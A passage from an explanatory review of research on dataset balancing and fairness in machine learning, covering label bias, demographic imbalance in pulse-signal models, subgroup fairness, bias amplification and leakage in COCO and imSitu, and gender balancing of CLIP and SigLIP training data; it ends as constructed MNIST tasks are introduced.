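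Flipped labels widened the gap most where other features were strong proxies for the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status in Adult, and 0.98 for race in Crime, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 in Folktables. In COMPAS, the groups were hard to tell apart from the other features, so flipping labels in one group lowered the true positive rates of both. When they removed the strongest proxies from Adult one by one, flipped labels widened the gap less.

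They also argue that a group may be better off absent from the training data than present with biased labels. When 20% of positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 13 ± 6 points for marital status in Adult. The reductions were 11 ± 17 points for Crime and 9 ± 17 points for German credit, so the evidence is weak outside Adult.

Small test sets also limit the main finding. A tenth of the German data is 100 people, of whom only about 11 are young and good risks. The gap on the unchanged data had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, so a moderate effect of underrepresentation could go unnoticed. Ceccon and colleagues still recommend collecting high-quality data from disadvantaged groups, mainly to test models reliably.

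### Group shares in pulse signals

Removing part of a group changes both its share and the total amount of data. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (2025) distinguishes sample size bias from underrepresentation bias partly for this reason and partly because writers use "sampling bias" inconsistently. Aston, Krishnadas and colleagues (2026) held the total fixed in *Investigation of the Impact of Demographic Imbalance in the Training Data*, a study by Britain's National Physical Laboratory. They trained models to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from optical pulse recordings of critical care patients.

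In the experiments on sex, each training set had 20,000 recordings, half with the irregular rhythm and half with a normal one. The share of women was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and it was the same in both classes. The base rates were therefore equal whenever both sexes were present, and only the group sizes varied. The test set had 2,000 recordings for each of the four combinations of sex and rhythm.

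The effect depended on the input. A neural network that received the raw signal was most accurate when the training and test patients were of the same sex. The share of women hardly affected a random forest that received hand-designed measures of the heartbeat, such as the variation between beats, and slightly affected a network that received the signal's frequencies. For age, the frequency network was stable, but the random forest was much less accurate after training on patients aged 46 to 60.

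Training on more data from a group did not always improve accuracy for that group. With hand-designed measures, the model trained only on white patients was the most accurate on Black patients, and the model trained only on Black patients was the least accurate. Aston and colleagues suggest that skin pigmentation alters the optical signal, which could explain poor signals from darker skin, but the small number of patients may matter as much. Each ethnic group supplied 4,000 training recordings, but among the Hispanic patients with the irregular rhythm, two of the five subsets each came from a single person. A model trained on thousands of recordings from a few people can learn the characteristics of those people instead of the condition.

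Some of the comparisons are also uninformative. In the age and body mass tests, several models using hand-designed measures were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing when the classes are equal in size. Models using the raw signal mostly scored between 72% and 80% on the common test set, whichever group they were trained on, although Aston and colleagues conclude that these models depend strongly on ethnicity. Differences were larger when both the training and the test patients changed. The study reports accuracy per group but not true positive rates, so readers cannot tell which kind of error changed.

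Together, the two studies suggest that a group's size matters little when the same evidence predicts the class in every group, and more when the evidence differs between groups and the model is sensitive to that difference. Neither study supports balancing group sizes as a general remedy.

### Several protected attributes at once

Each added binary attribute doubles the number of cells. Six binary attributes and a binary class label make 128 cells, so 1,000 records would average fewer than eight per cell. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that small subgroups make both the model and the measurement of its fairness unreliable. For example, a true positive rate of 70% measured on ten people has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

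Checking each attribute separately avoids small groups but can miss serious differences. Suppose that there are 100 qualified applicants in each combination of race and sex, and a classifier accepts the following numbers:

| | Men | Women | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| Black | 60 | 90 | 75% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | |

There is no gap by sex or race, but white women and Black men are 30 points worse off than the others. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this "fairness gerrymandering" in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. In their example, a classifier accepts only blue men and green women, which equalises the false positive rates for men, women, blue people and green people.

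Kearns and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on four datasets, including a version of Adult with roughly even classes. One algorithm equalised false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, and another did so for very many subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. On three datasets, the first algorithm left much more unfairness in the subgroups than the second. On the fourth, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam, equalising the rates for each attribute was nearly enough to equalise them across the subgroups too.

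Their measure multiplies a subgroup's difference in false positive rate by its share of the data. On the crime data, the subgroup algorithm reduced the worst value from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup with a tenth of the data, that would cut the difference in false positive rate from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The model's error rose from 12% to 16%. Both algorithms constrain the model during training instead of balancing the data, and Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training data. Their results show that a subgroup's rate can differ even when the rates match for each attribute, but they don't measure how large the difference would be after balancing or for new people.

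FairBalance treats every combination of attributes as its own group. As a compromise for larger numbers of attributes, Kim and colleagues' training method enforces similar predictions for each attribute separately and for every subgroup above a minimum size. Subgroups below that size have no guarantee of their own.

### Labels that are wrong

All these weights depend on recorded labels. Ceccon and colleagues note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a record of new arrests overstates how often that group reoffends. Equalising the groups' base rates does not identify which records are wrong.

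If a fifth of the good young applicants in the German data, 22 people, had been wrongly recorded as bad risks, they would make up 22 of the 102 young applicants recorded as bad. Reweighing would give more weight to the 88 recorded as good and less to the 102. This could offset part of the harm if the errors were random, but the model would still learn from 22 wrong labels. If the errors mostly affected applicants from one district, the model could learn to reject people from that district.

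Testing on labels with the same errors would not reveal the problem. A classifier that reproduced every recorded label would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both age groups, which satisfies equalised odds. Measured against the truth, it would correctly classify all the good older applicants but only 80% of the good younger ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds is misleading when labels are biased, so their propositions assume that every label is correct.

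## COCO and imSitu: gender balanced for every label, and bias that remains

Photographs are harder to balance than tables of personal records because their labels cover only a few of the things they show. In the best-known example, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced the numbers of men and women within every label. This conditional balance is stricter than balancing only the totals, but by their measure it did not reduce the bias.

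COCO contains everyday photographs labelled with 80 types of object, often several per photograph. imSitu contains photographs of people, each labelled with one verb for the activity, such as "cooking". The gender labels are binary. They come from words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions for COCO, and from annotations of who is performing the activity for imSitu.

### Leakage and amplification

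Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Men Also Like Shopping*, 2017) found that a trained model can exaggerate a link in its training data, an effect they called bias amplification. In imSitu's training set, 33% of the cooking photographs show a man. Their model, which predicted activity and gender together, identified a man in only 16% of the photographs it labelled as cooking.

That comparison works only for models that predict gender, and most have no reason to. Wang and colleagues instead measured how well a second program could guess gender from a model's other outputs:

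1. Train a classifier, the "attacker", to guess a person's gender from the true labels of a photograph. Its accuracy on new photographs is the dataset leakage. Attackers face equal numbers of men and women, so 50% is chance.
2. Train another attacker on the outputs of the model that recognises objects or activities. Its accuracy is the model leakage.
3. Flip true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model, judged by F-score, and measure dataset leakage again. This estimates what a model with purely random errors would reveal.
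4. Subtract this adjusted dataset leakage from the model leakage. The difference is the bias amplification.

On the original COCO data, the attacker predicted gender correctly 70.46% of the time from the model's outputs and 60.53% of the time from the flipped labels, an amplification of 9.93 points.

### Balancing every label

Let m(y) and w(y) be the numbers of men and women in photographs with label y. Wang and colleagues required every label to satisfy

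1/α < m(y)/w(y) < α.

With α = 3, neither gender can outnumber the other by more than three to one for any label, and α = 1 requires equal numbers. In imSitu, the researchers discarded photographs of the more common gender for each verb. In COCO, removing a photograph changes the counts for every object in it, so they went through the objects repeatedly until all of them were within the limit. The lowest limit they achieved in COCO was a ratio of 1.08.

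| | COCO, original | COCO, α = 1 | imSitu, original | imSitu, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Dataset leakage (%) | 67.72 | 53.15 | 68.26 | 53.99 |
| Adjusted dataset leakage (%) | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
| Model leakage (%) | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
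| F-score | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

After balancing, the true labels carried almost no information about gender, but the models' outputs still carried some. Amplification stayed about the same on both datasets, and the looser limits of 3 and 2 also changed it by less than a point. The small increase on COCO means little because the model leakage on the balanced set has an uncertainty of 1.11 points.

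### Cues without labels

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on features that nobody had labelled and that therefore nobody could balance. Their example is children in cooking scenes. Suppose there are 100 photographs for each combination of gender and cooking, with children in some of them:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, with a child | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Not cooking, with a child | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

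Cooking and gender are independent here. But 60 of the 90 photographs with a child show cooking, so a model can use the presence of a child to predict cooking. If it does, it will predict cooking more often for women, because children appear in 60 of the women's photographs and only 30 of the men's.

Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but later studies have looked for such cues. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to guess gender from whole and altered COCO photographs. The area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, was 93.4% for whole photographs and 70.8% when a black rectangle covered the person. A simple model given only the average amounts of red, green and blue reached 58.0%, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields while women tended to appear in close-up.

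Meister and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women overall, and the score with the people covered was 69.4%. They did not balance gender for each labelled object, so those objects may have contributed to the score.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, balanced gender for 12 objects in COCO. They trained a network to predict gender and estimated that 46% of the evidence it used lay outside the person. As they masked more of the person in one photograph, the network focused more on skis and ski poles, which were not labelled in this sample. This confirms that unlabelled cues to gender survive balancing, but not that a network trained to recognise objects would use them.

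Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, came closer to a test by changing the training photographs. They masked the people in COCO and used an image generator to paint a man into one copy of each scene and a woman into another. This made the surroundings, labelled or not, nearly the same for both genders. The table gives amplification in points for three networks and average precision for one of them. Amplification is measured with a slightly different leakage score. All the test photographs were real.

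| Training data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B | Precision, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 66.4 |
| Subsampled | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 58.3 |
| Upsampled | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 62.6 |
| Painted people | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 66.0 |

Painting reduced amplification by 41% to 55%, compared with 25% to 28% for upsampling, which balances only the labelled objects. The hypothesis predicts this extra reduction. The remaining amplification may come from the people themselves, since the painted men and women still differ in hair and clothing.

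The generator can also introduce a new cue. When Hirota and colleagues mixed real photographs with ones the generator had repainted, the model learned to associate traces of the repainting with women. It then predicted "woman" much more often for photographs in which only a body part had been repainted.

### Fewer photographs

Besides unlabelled cues, the smaller training set may explain why balancing failed. The balanced COCO set has 27% of the original photographs, and the F-score fell by almost 11 points. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a subsample may depend more on whatever easy cues remain. In their results, subsampling reduced amplification by 19% at most and not at all for ConvNeXt-B, whereas upsampling, which keeps every photograph, reduced it for all three networks. The claim that balancing makes no difference is therefore too strong, at least for COCO.

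The adjustment for accuracy estimates only what random errors would reveal, but a model trained on fewer photographs may make different systematic errors. A model trained on 6,156 photographs drawn at random from the original set would have been a useful comparison.

### Combinations of objects

Balancing single labels can also leave their combinations unbalanced, as with sex and race among the job applicants. Even if phones and handbags each appear equally often with women and men, most photographs that contain both may show women. This matters for COCO because 78.8% of its photographs have more than one labelled object.

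In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) demonstrated the effect with images of handwritten digits. They divided the digits into two groups and used white pixels in three corners as labels. Each pixel was equally common in both groups, but 80% of the images with a particular pair of pixels belonged to one group. This share rose to 92% in the model's predictions, while measures based on single labels showed no amplification.

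Combinations of labels probably explain little of what Wang and colleagues found, though. Their attackers received all the labels of a photograph together, so dataset leakage includes any information about gender in the combinations. On balanced COCO, this leakage was only 3 points above chance. In imSitu each photograph has a single verb, so there are no combinations, yet the amplification was twice as large as in COCO.

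### Leakage and unequal errors

The format of the outputs may explain more. The attackers received yes-or-no labels for dataset leakage but the model's raw scores for model leakage. An imSitu label names one verb, whereas the model gives a separate score to each of more than 200 verbs. Even when the correct verb scores highest, the other scores can contain hints about gender. Some of the measured amplification could therefore exist without any difference in the final predictions.

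Suppose a model gives every woman who is cooking a score of 3 and every man who is cooking a score of 2. Women who are not cooking get −2, and men who are not cooking get −3. With a cut-off of 0, every prediction is correct, so equalised odds holds. But the scores reveal everyone's gender, so model leakage is 100%.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose half of each gender is cooking, and a model has these rates:

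| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |
| Share labelled as cooking | 55% | 55% |

An attacker who receives only the yes-or-no predictions can do no better than chance, although the true positive rate gap is 20 points.

Wang and colleagues showed that outputs can still contain information about gender after conditional balancing. They did not report true or false positive rates for men and women, so their experiment does not show that error rates remain unequal. Balancing did reduce model leakage above chance, by 35% on COCO (from 20.46 to 13.22 points) and by 8% on imSitu.

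### Criticism of amplification measures

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several faults in the original measure from *Men Also Like Shopping*. One is that the measure treats a label as linked to men if more than half of its photographs show men. In COCO, 56% of the photographs with an oven show a man, so the measure links ovens to men. But 71% of all the photographs show men, so ovens are more common in photographs of women than in photographs of men.

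The original measure also mixes errors in predicting objects with errors in predicting gender. Men appeared in 70% of the COCO photographs with keyboards and in 83% of the model's predictions of keyboards. The share rose even though the model predicted too few keyboards in photographs of men, because it predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present.

The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the photographs, more than the true share. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for predicting "man" to correct this, average bias amplification on COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so almost all of it had come from predicting "man" too often.

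Their replacement measures the two directions separately. To measure how gender affects object predictions, it compares how often the model predicts an object for each gender with how often the object is present. A change counts as positive if it strengthens the existing link between gender and object. They also recommend training the model several times, because fairness measures can vary considerably between equally accurate models.

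Even this version does not measure whether error rates differ between groups. A model can reproduce the links in its data exactly and still have different error rates for different groups. For the COMPAS risk scores, Wang and Russakovsky found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off, but large differences in false positive rate between two racial groups.

Tokas and colleagues add that the replacement is zero on balanced data, where there is no existing link to strengthen. They also criticise leakage amplification because it does not separate the two directions and depends on the choice of attacker. In their balanced COCO sample it was close to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 10 points in a sample of the same size. Different networks and attackers may explain the disagreement, but it makes the original figure less reliable. Wang and colleagues had varied the attacker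 and found differences of about 2 points, but only on the unbalanced COCO data.

Tokas and colleagues propose a measure that divides the difference between model bias and dataset bias by their sum. A dataset counts as unbiased under this measure only if its cells are equal. If an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, hiring is independent of gender, but the data still count as biased. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for such cases.

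### When amplification occurs

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, controlled the link between class and group. They created two groups by inverting some images, as in a photographic negative, and varied how often each class was inverted. The models did not amplify bias when inversion was equally common in both classes, but this largely follows from the definition of the measure they used, which was Wang and Russakovsky's. When class and group were partly linked, the models generally amplified the link.

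Amplification also depended on the amount of training data. It rose as Hall and colleagues reduced the data, then fell when the training set became very small. This is another reason to suspect that the size of the balanced COCO set affected the result, although they tested the effect of size only in data where class and group were linked.

In another experiment, they overlaid two images, one determining the class and the other the group. The models amplified the link between class and group mainly when the group image was easier to see, and weakened it when the class image was clearer. COCO fits this pattern, since in *Men Also Do Laundry* the influence of gender on object predictions increased with the person's size in the photograph (correlation 0.89).

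### Removing gender from the features

Wang and colleagues' own remedy was adversarial training. The main network learns to recognise objects while a second network, the critic, learns to predict gender from one of the main network's internal layers. The main network minimises its own error minus a multiple of the critic's error, which favours features that help it recognise objects but don't help the critic predict gender.

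| Training | COCO amplification | COCO F-score | imSitu amplification | imSitu F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Adversarial | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
| Balanced and adversarial | 2.51 | 38.98 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

Adversarial training alone cut amplification by more than half and reduced accuracy slightly. Adding balanced data reduced amplification further, but the F-score fell sharply. Hirota and colleagues also found the lowest leakage with adversarial training, between 3.3 and 4.7 points, although average precision dropped by 3 to 7 points. But the result depends on the measure. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, adversarial training on COCO raised the amplification score that includes combinations of objects from 14.5 to 17.1.

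Meister and colleagues examined a version of the method that erases parts of the photograph instead of internal features. They found that 76.8% of the erased pixels were in the background. This is partly expected, because a person fills only 13% to 18% of a COCO photograph on average. But the method erased about a fifth of the background, which can include objects the model has to recognise.

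## CLIP: balancing a web-scale set of images and captions

An engineer can balance COCO using its fixed list of 80 objects, but CLIP learns from web images and their captions and has no such list. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a caption into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well the image and caption match. Training raises the scores of true pairs above those of mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate captions, such as "nurse" and "doctor", and the model converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. Since users choose the classes after training, anyone who balances the training data has to guess which ones will matter.

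Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models to find out what balancing can achieve. They note that equalised odds does not extend easily to a model with an open vocabulary, so they instead measure two kinds of bias, which correspond closely to balancing totals and balancing combinations.

### Overall shares and associations

Representation bias concerns how common each group is overall. Let s_k be 1 if an example belongs to group k and 0 otherwise, let π_k be the share that the group ought to have, and let E stand for the average over the data. The representation bias of a dataset is the largest shortfall or excess of any group:

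max over k of |π_k − E[s_k]|.

If 80% of the images show men and the target is 50%, the bias is 30 points. Association bias concerns how strongly a group is tied to a label, such as an occupation. With y_r equal to 1 if label r applies, it is

max over k and r of |E[y_r | s_k = 1] − E[y_r | s_k = 0]|.

For the 900 invented job applications, with a target of half men and half women, the two measures respond very differently to each kind of balancing:

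| Target | Representation bias (points) | Association bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 36 |
| Class balance | 11 | 58 |
| Group balance | 0 | 36 |
| Class and group balance | 0 | 60 |
| Joint balance | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional balance | 0 | 0 |

Both measures also apply to a trained model, with its probabilities replacing the recorded labels. A model has representation bias if it gives "man" a higher average probability than "woman". It has association bias if it gives "nurse" a higher average probability for photographs of women than of men.

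### Finding the weights

The balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, looks for a weight q for every example that satisfies two sets of constraints:

- |E[q(s_k − π_k)]| ≤ ε_R for every group
- |E[q(s_k − π_k)y_r]| ≤ ε_D for every group and label

The first set limits representation bias. With zero tolerance, the second requires every group to have its target share among the examples with label r. Together they make group and label uncorrelated, and therefore independent, since each variable is either 0 or 1. For the job applications, this amounts to conditional balance.

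The tolerance ε_D is a share of the whole dataset, not of the examples with that label. If ε_D were 0.01, the constraint would have no effect on an occupation that appears in fewer than 1% of the examples, even if all of those examples showed men.

Deciding outright which examples to keep is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no efficient general method is known. M4 therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and keeps it with that probability. Among the possible weights, it looks for those that minimise

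½E[u(q − η)²] + V × (total violation of the constraints),

where η is the share of the data to keep, u is the usefulness of an example and V sets how strictly to enforce the constraints. If all examples are equally useful, the solution is

q = η − (v·a + μ),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Here a lists how much the example contributes to each constraint, v holds a penalty for each constraint, and μ keeps the average weight at η.

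The penalties start at zero, so every example starts with the weight η. The algorithm then adjusts the penalties after each example. If men are too common among pilots, the penalty on that combination rises, which lowers the weight of images of male pilots and raises the weight of other images of pilots. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the best solution. The number of examples it needs depends on the number of groups and labels, not on the size of the dataset, so it is practical for billions of images.

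They chose the largest η at which the constraints could still be met. For the job applications this would be 58%, the share left after conditional balancing. For the web data it was 90%.

The weights also require labels for gender and occupation, which web images lack. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labelled the images with a classifier and the captions by searching for certain words, so the labels record perceived gender and contain errors. They kept the image and caption labels separate and balanced every combination, because merging them can hide a correlation between gender and occupation. In their eight-row example, the correlation is 0.58 in the images and −0.60 in the captions, but zero if a label counts as present whenever it appears in either source.

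### Effects on the two biases

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained each CLIP model on a billion image–caption pairs from an English part of WebLI, a Google collection of web data. Each model's image network had about 30 or 100 million parameters, and its text network had as many. The researchers compared the original data with two balanced versions. The first balanced perceived gender overall and removed its correlation with occupation. The second also removed the correlation between perceived gender and 42 possible proxies, such as "briefcase", "computer" and "machine", which they obtained from a language model. The concern, as with the unlabelled children in COCO, was that a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which would still be correlated with men.

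To measure representation bias, the researchers had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 images from ImageNet, a collection mostly of objects and animals. Without evidence of gender, a model should favour neither word. Training on more of the original data barely reduced the preference for "man", but balancing the data reduced it more. Adding the proxies reduced it further, especially in models that used longer lists of numbers and were trained on more data.

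To measure association bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the average probability of each occupation for photographs of men and photographs of women. Longer training on the original data made this bias worse. Balancing reduced it, but adding proxies gave a worse result than balancing gender and occupation alone. They suggest that the extra constraints conflict with the original ones when the data cannot satisfy them all. They also warn that an incomplete list of proxies can strengthen the dependence it is meant to remove.

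The models had not simply become blind to gender. Balancing made no significant difference to how well they told men from women in photographs.

### Balancing from the start or at the end

In other runs, the training data switched from original to balanced, or the reverse, after 10% or 90% of training. Representation bias depended heavily on which data came last, even when it made up only the final 10% of training. Fine-tuning briefly on balanced data therefore removed much of the bias, and training briefly on the original data brought much of it back.

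Association bias changed gradually. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and it made little difference whether that data came early or late. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing from the start.

The difference may arise because a general preference for "man" depends on only a small shift in how the model encodes two words, which a few updates can reverse. Links between gender and occupations involve many words and visual features, so undoing them would take longer. The experiments did not test this explanation.

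### How much bias remained

The clearest figures come from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that predicts whether each image and caption match instead of ranking the captions against one another. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained one version on 10 billion examples without balancing and another with balancing, including the proxies. They then had each model choose which of two random photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, showed a nurse, for instance. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest. FairFace and UTKFace contain faces, and MIAP contains more varied scenes.

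| Photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model without balancing chose the favoured gender 69% of the time for its most skewed occupation, compared with 65% for the balanced model. Balancing reduced the bias by 12% to 28% across the three collections, so most of it remained. Balancing without proxies might have reduced it more, given the results for CLIP. But even the best version would probably leave some bias, because of label errors and unlisted proxies.

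Memorisation is the proposed cause of the collapse on CelebA, but it is unlikely to explain the bias that remained in the CLIP models, because they were trained on most of their examples once and on the others twice.

### Classification and retrieval

Balancing improved CLIP's image classification on average but made it worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Both effects were statistically significant. They arose because balancing removed many images of people. The number of objects that a detector labelled "adult" fell by about 25%. Few ImageNet photographs have labels that concern people, but about 40% of COCO images have captions that mention them. Discarding images of people at random, without balancing, produced the same pattern of gains and losses.

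The definition of association bias may be one reason why balancing removed so many images of people. It compares images of women with all other images, including those of empty streets. An occupation such as "nurse" is then independent of "woman" only if it is equally common in both sets. Since nearly all images of nurses show people, removing some of these images is an easy way to move towards independence. Comparing images of women only with images of men would avoid this.

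In the SigLIP models, balancing raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.5% and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five from 86.0% to 87.1%, so the trade-off seen with CLIP did not appear. The SigLIP training data excluded poorly matched images and captions, and the loss function and amount of training also differed from the CLIP experiments, so it is unclear which change removed the trade-off. Replacing words such as "she" and "gentlemen" in the captions with neutral ones also limited the trade-off, since it does not require discarding any images.

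### Balancing in a released model

In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) applied the same filtering methods to the training data of a model family that Google DeepMind released. They report representation bias as the distance from an even split, so 35.5 means the model prefers "man" for 85.5% of random images. They also report the largest difference in accuracy between income levels on Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from homes around the world.

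| Model size | Representation bias, SigLIP | Same, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Same, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| 303 million | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| 400 million | 33.9 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 28.1 |

Representation bias fell sharply, while the difference in accuracy barely changed. But this is weak evidence about whether gender balancing equalises errors, because the filtering targeted gender and the accuracy gap is between income groups. Tschannen and colleagues do not report association bias, and SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and a different mix of languages.

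More data alone would probably not have produced the fall. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models on unbalanced sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs, using the same amount of computation for each. At every size, the models matched 83% to 88% of random images with "man". Association bias did not fall between 10 and 100 billion pairs either.

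Ordinary quality filtering can change representation bias too. In the same study, training on 5 billion English pairs selected with CLIP for a good match between image and text gave a final bias of 14, compared with 31 for a random set of the same size and 36 for a different quality filter. The bias for the CLIP-filtered set varied between 11 and 27 during training, so a single measurement should be treated with caution. The fall in SigLIP 2 is more convincing because it appears at every model size.

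### Associations in the LAION-400M data

Measuring both kinds of bias in web data used to be difficult because nobody had labelled the people in it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled about 200 million depictions of people in a public dataset used to train several CLIP models. Men made up 42% and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed.

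People whom the classifier labelled as Middle Eastern were a small part of the data, but their share was about three times as large among images whose captions contained crime-related words. The groups' overall shares do not show this association, and balancing them would not weaken it.

For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues then calculated the proportion of women in the matching images that showed only women or only men. A straight-line fit on this proportion explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories in one CLIP model's gender bias, depending on the test photographs. It explained about 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, although these models were trained on a related dataset, not LAION-400M.

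This is good evidence that associations in the data carry over to the model. It does not measure a general preference for men, because the fitted line's intercept absorbs any preference common to all categories. It also does not show what rebalancing would achieve, since Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any models. They suggest that some of the unexplained variation comes from indirect links, in which a word often appears with another word that is tied to one gender.

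### Bias measures and error rates

Neither kind of bias is a direct measure of error. Most of the images used to test representation bias contain nothing that would make "man" or "woman" correct. FairFace photographs have no occupation labels, so association bias measured on them shows which gender a model links to nursing, but not how often it fails to recognise a male nurse.

Equal error rates can even require some association bias. Suppose that a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f for both sexes. If the base rates are b₁ and b₀, the difference in how often it predicts the positive class is

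(b₁ − b₀)(t − f).

When error rates are equal, the difference in selection rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is useless. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried M4 on the Adult data, where the difference between men and women in predicted high incomes fell from 18.6 to 9.1 points. The remaining difference could occur with equal error rates, because the base rates are 31% and 11%. A classifier that recognised 55% of high earners of each sex and wrongly selected 8% of the others would have a difference of 9.4 points. The paper does not report the error rates needed to check whether they were equal.

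Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured differences in accuracy, which they relate to equalised odds. They conclude that more data reduces these differences, but their results are mixed. As the training data grew from 1 to 100 billion pairs, the accuracy gap between income levels fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the smallest model, hardly changed for the largest and rose slightly for the middle one. The gap between world regions fell for all three models, but by less than a point each.

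Other studies have found unequal errors in CLIP but did not test whether balancing removes them. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that a small CLIP model had accuracies of 83.2% and 89.2% for the two genders on a version of COCO, while a larger one had a gap of 1.1 points. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) finds that the gender gaps in recognising certain occupations are much larger than the average gap over all occupations.

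A larger model does not reliably reduce bias, however. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis and Kompatsiaris, 2026) compared 194 public models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet and 0.48 on CelebA, but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a test with several spurious correlations at once. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to worst-group accuracy, and curated datasets brought improvements of up to 25% over uncurated ones at a comparable scale. Curation can involve more than balancing, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of equalising either the groups or their associations.

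## Digits, product reviews and celebrity faces: when joint balancing works and when it fails

Joint balancing narrowed the gaps on the tweets and the biographies but did not close them, and similar balancing left most of the bias in the CLIP models. The reason is hard to find with real data, because nobody knows exactly how class, attribute and input are connected. Schrouff and colleagues therefore built four tasks in which they controlled those connections. Joint balancing worked on digits with coloured noise but failed on two variants of that task. On product reviews it made error rates more equal but lowered accuracy.

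### Causal graphs and the parts of an input

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be correlated, for instance because they have a common cause. The missing arrows imply that certain variables are independent, sometimes only among examples that share the value of a third variable.

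Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The class part is causally connected only to the class, the attribute part only to the attribute, and the mixed part to both. Suppose a model has to recognise animals in wildlife photographs and the attribute is the landscape. The animal's shape belongs to the class part and the snow or grass to the attribute part. The colour of the fur is mixed, because it depends on both the species and where the animal lives. The model receives only pixels, so an engineer cannot simply delete the parts the model should ignore.

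The direction of causation also matters. In an anti-causal task, the class causes the input, as when the digit someone wants to write determines the shape on the paper. In a causal task, the input causes the class, as when people read a review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In both, a hidden common cause can create an association between the class and the attribute, which joint balancing is meant to remove.

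### Four constructed tasks

Three of the tasks use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and Schrouff and colleagues replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise.

- **Coloured noise:** The attribute is the colour. In the skewed training set, 95% of the small digits have red noise and 90% of the large ones have blue. The totals are nearly even, but the cells hold about 47.5%, 2.5%, 5% and 45% of the images.
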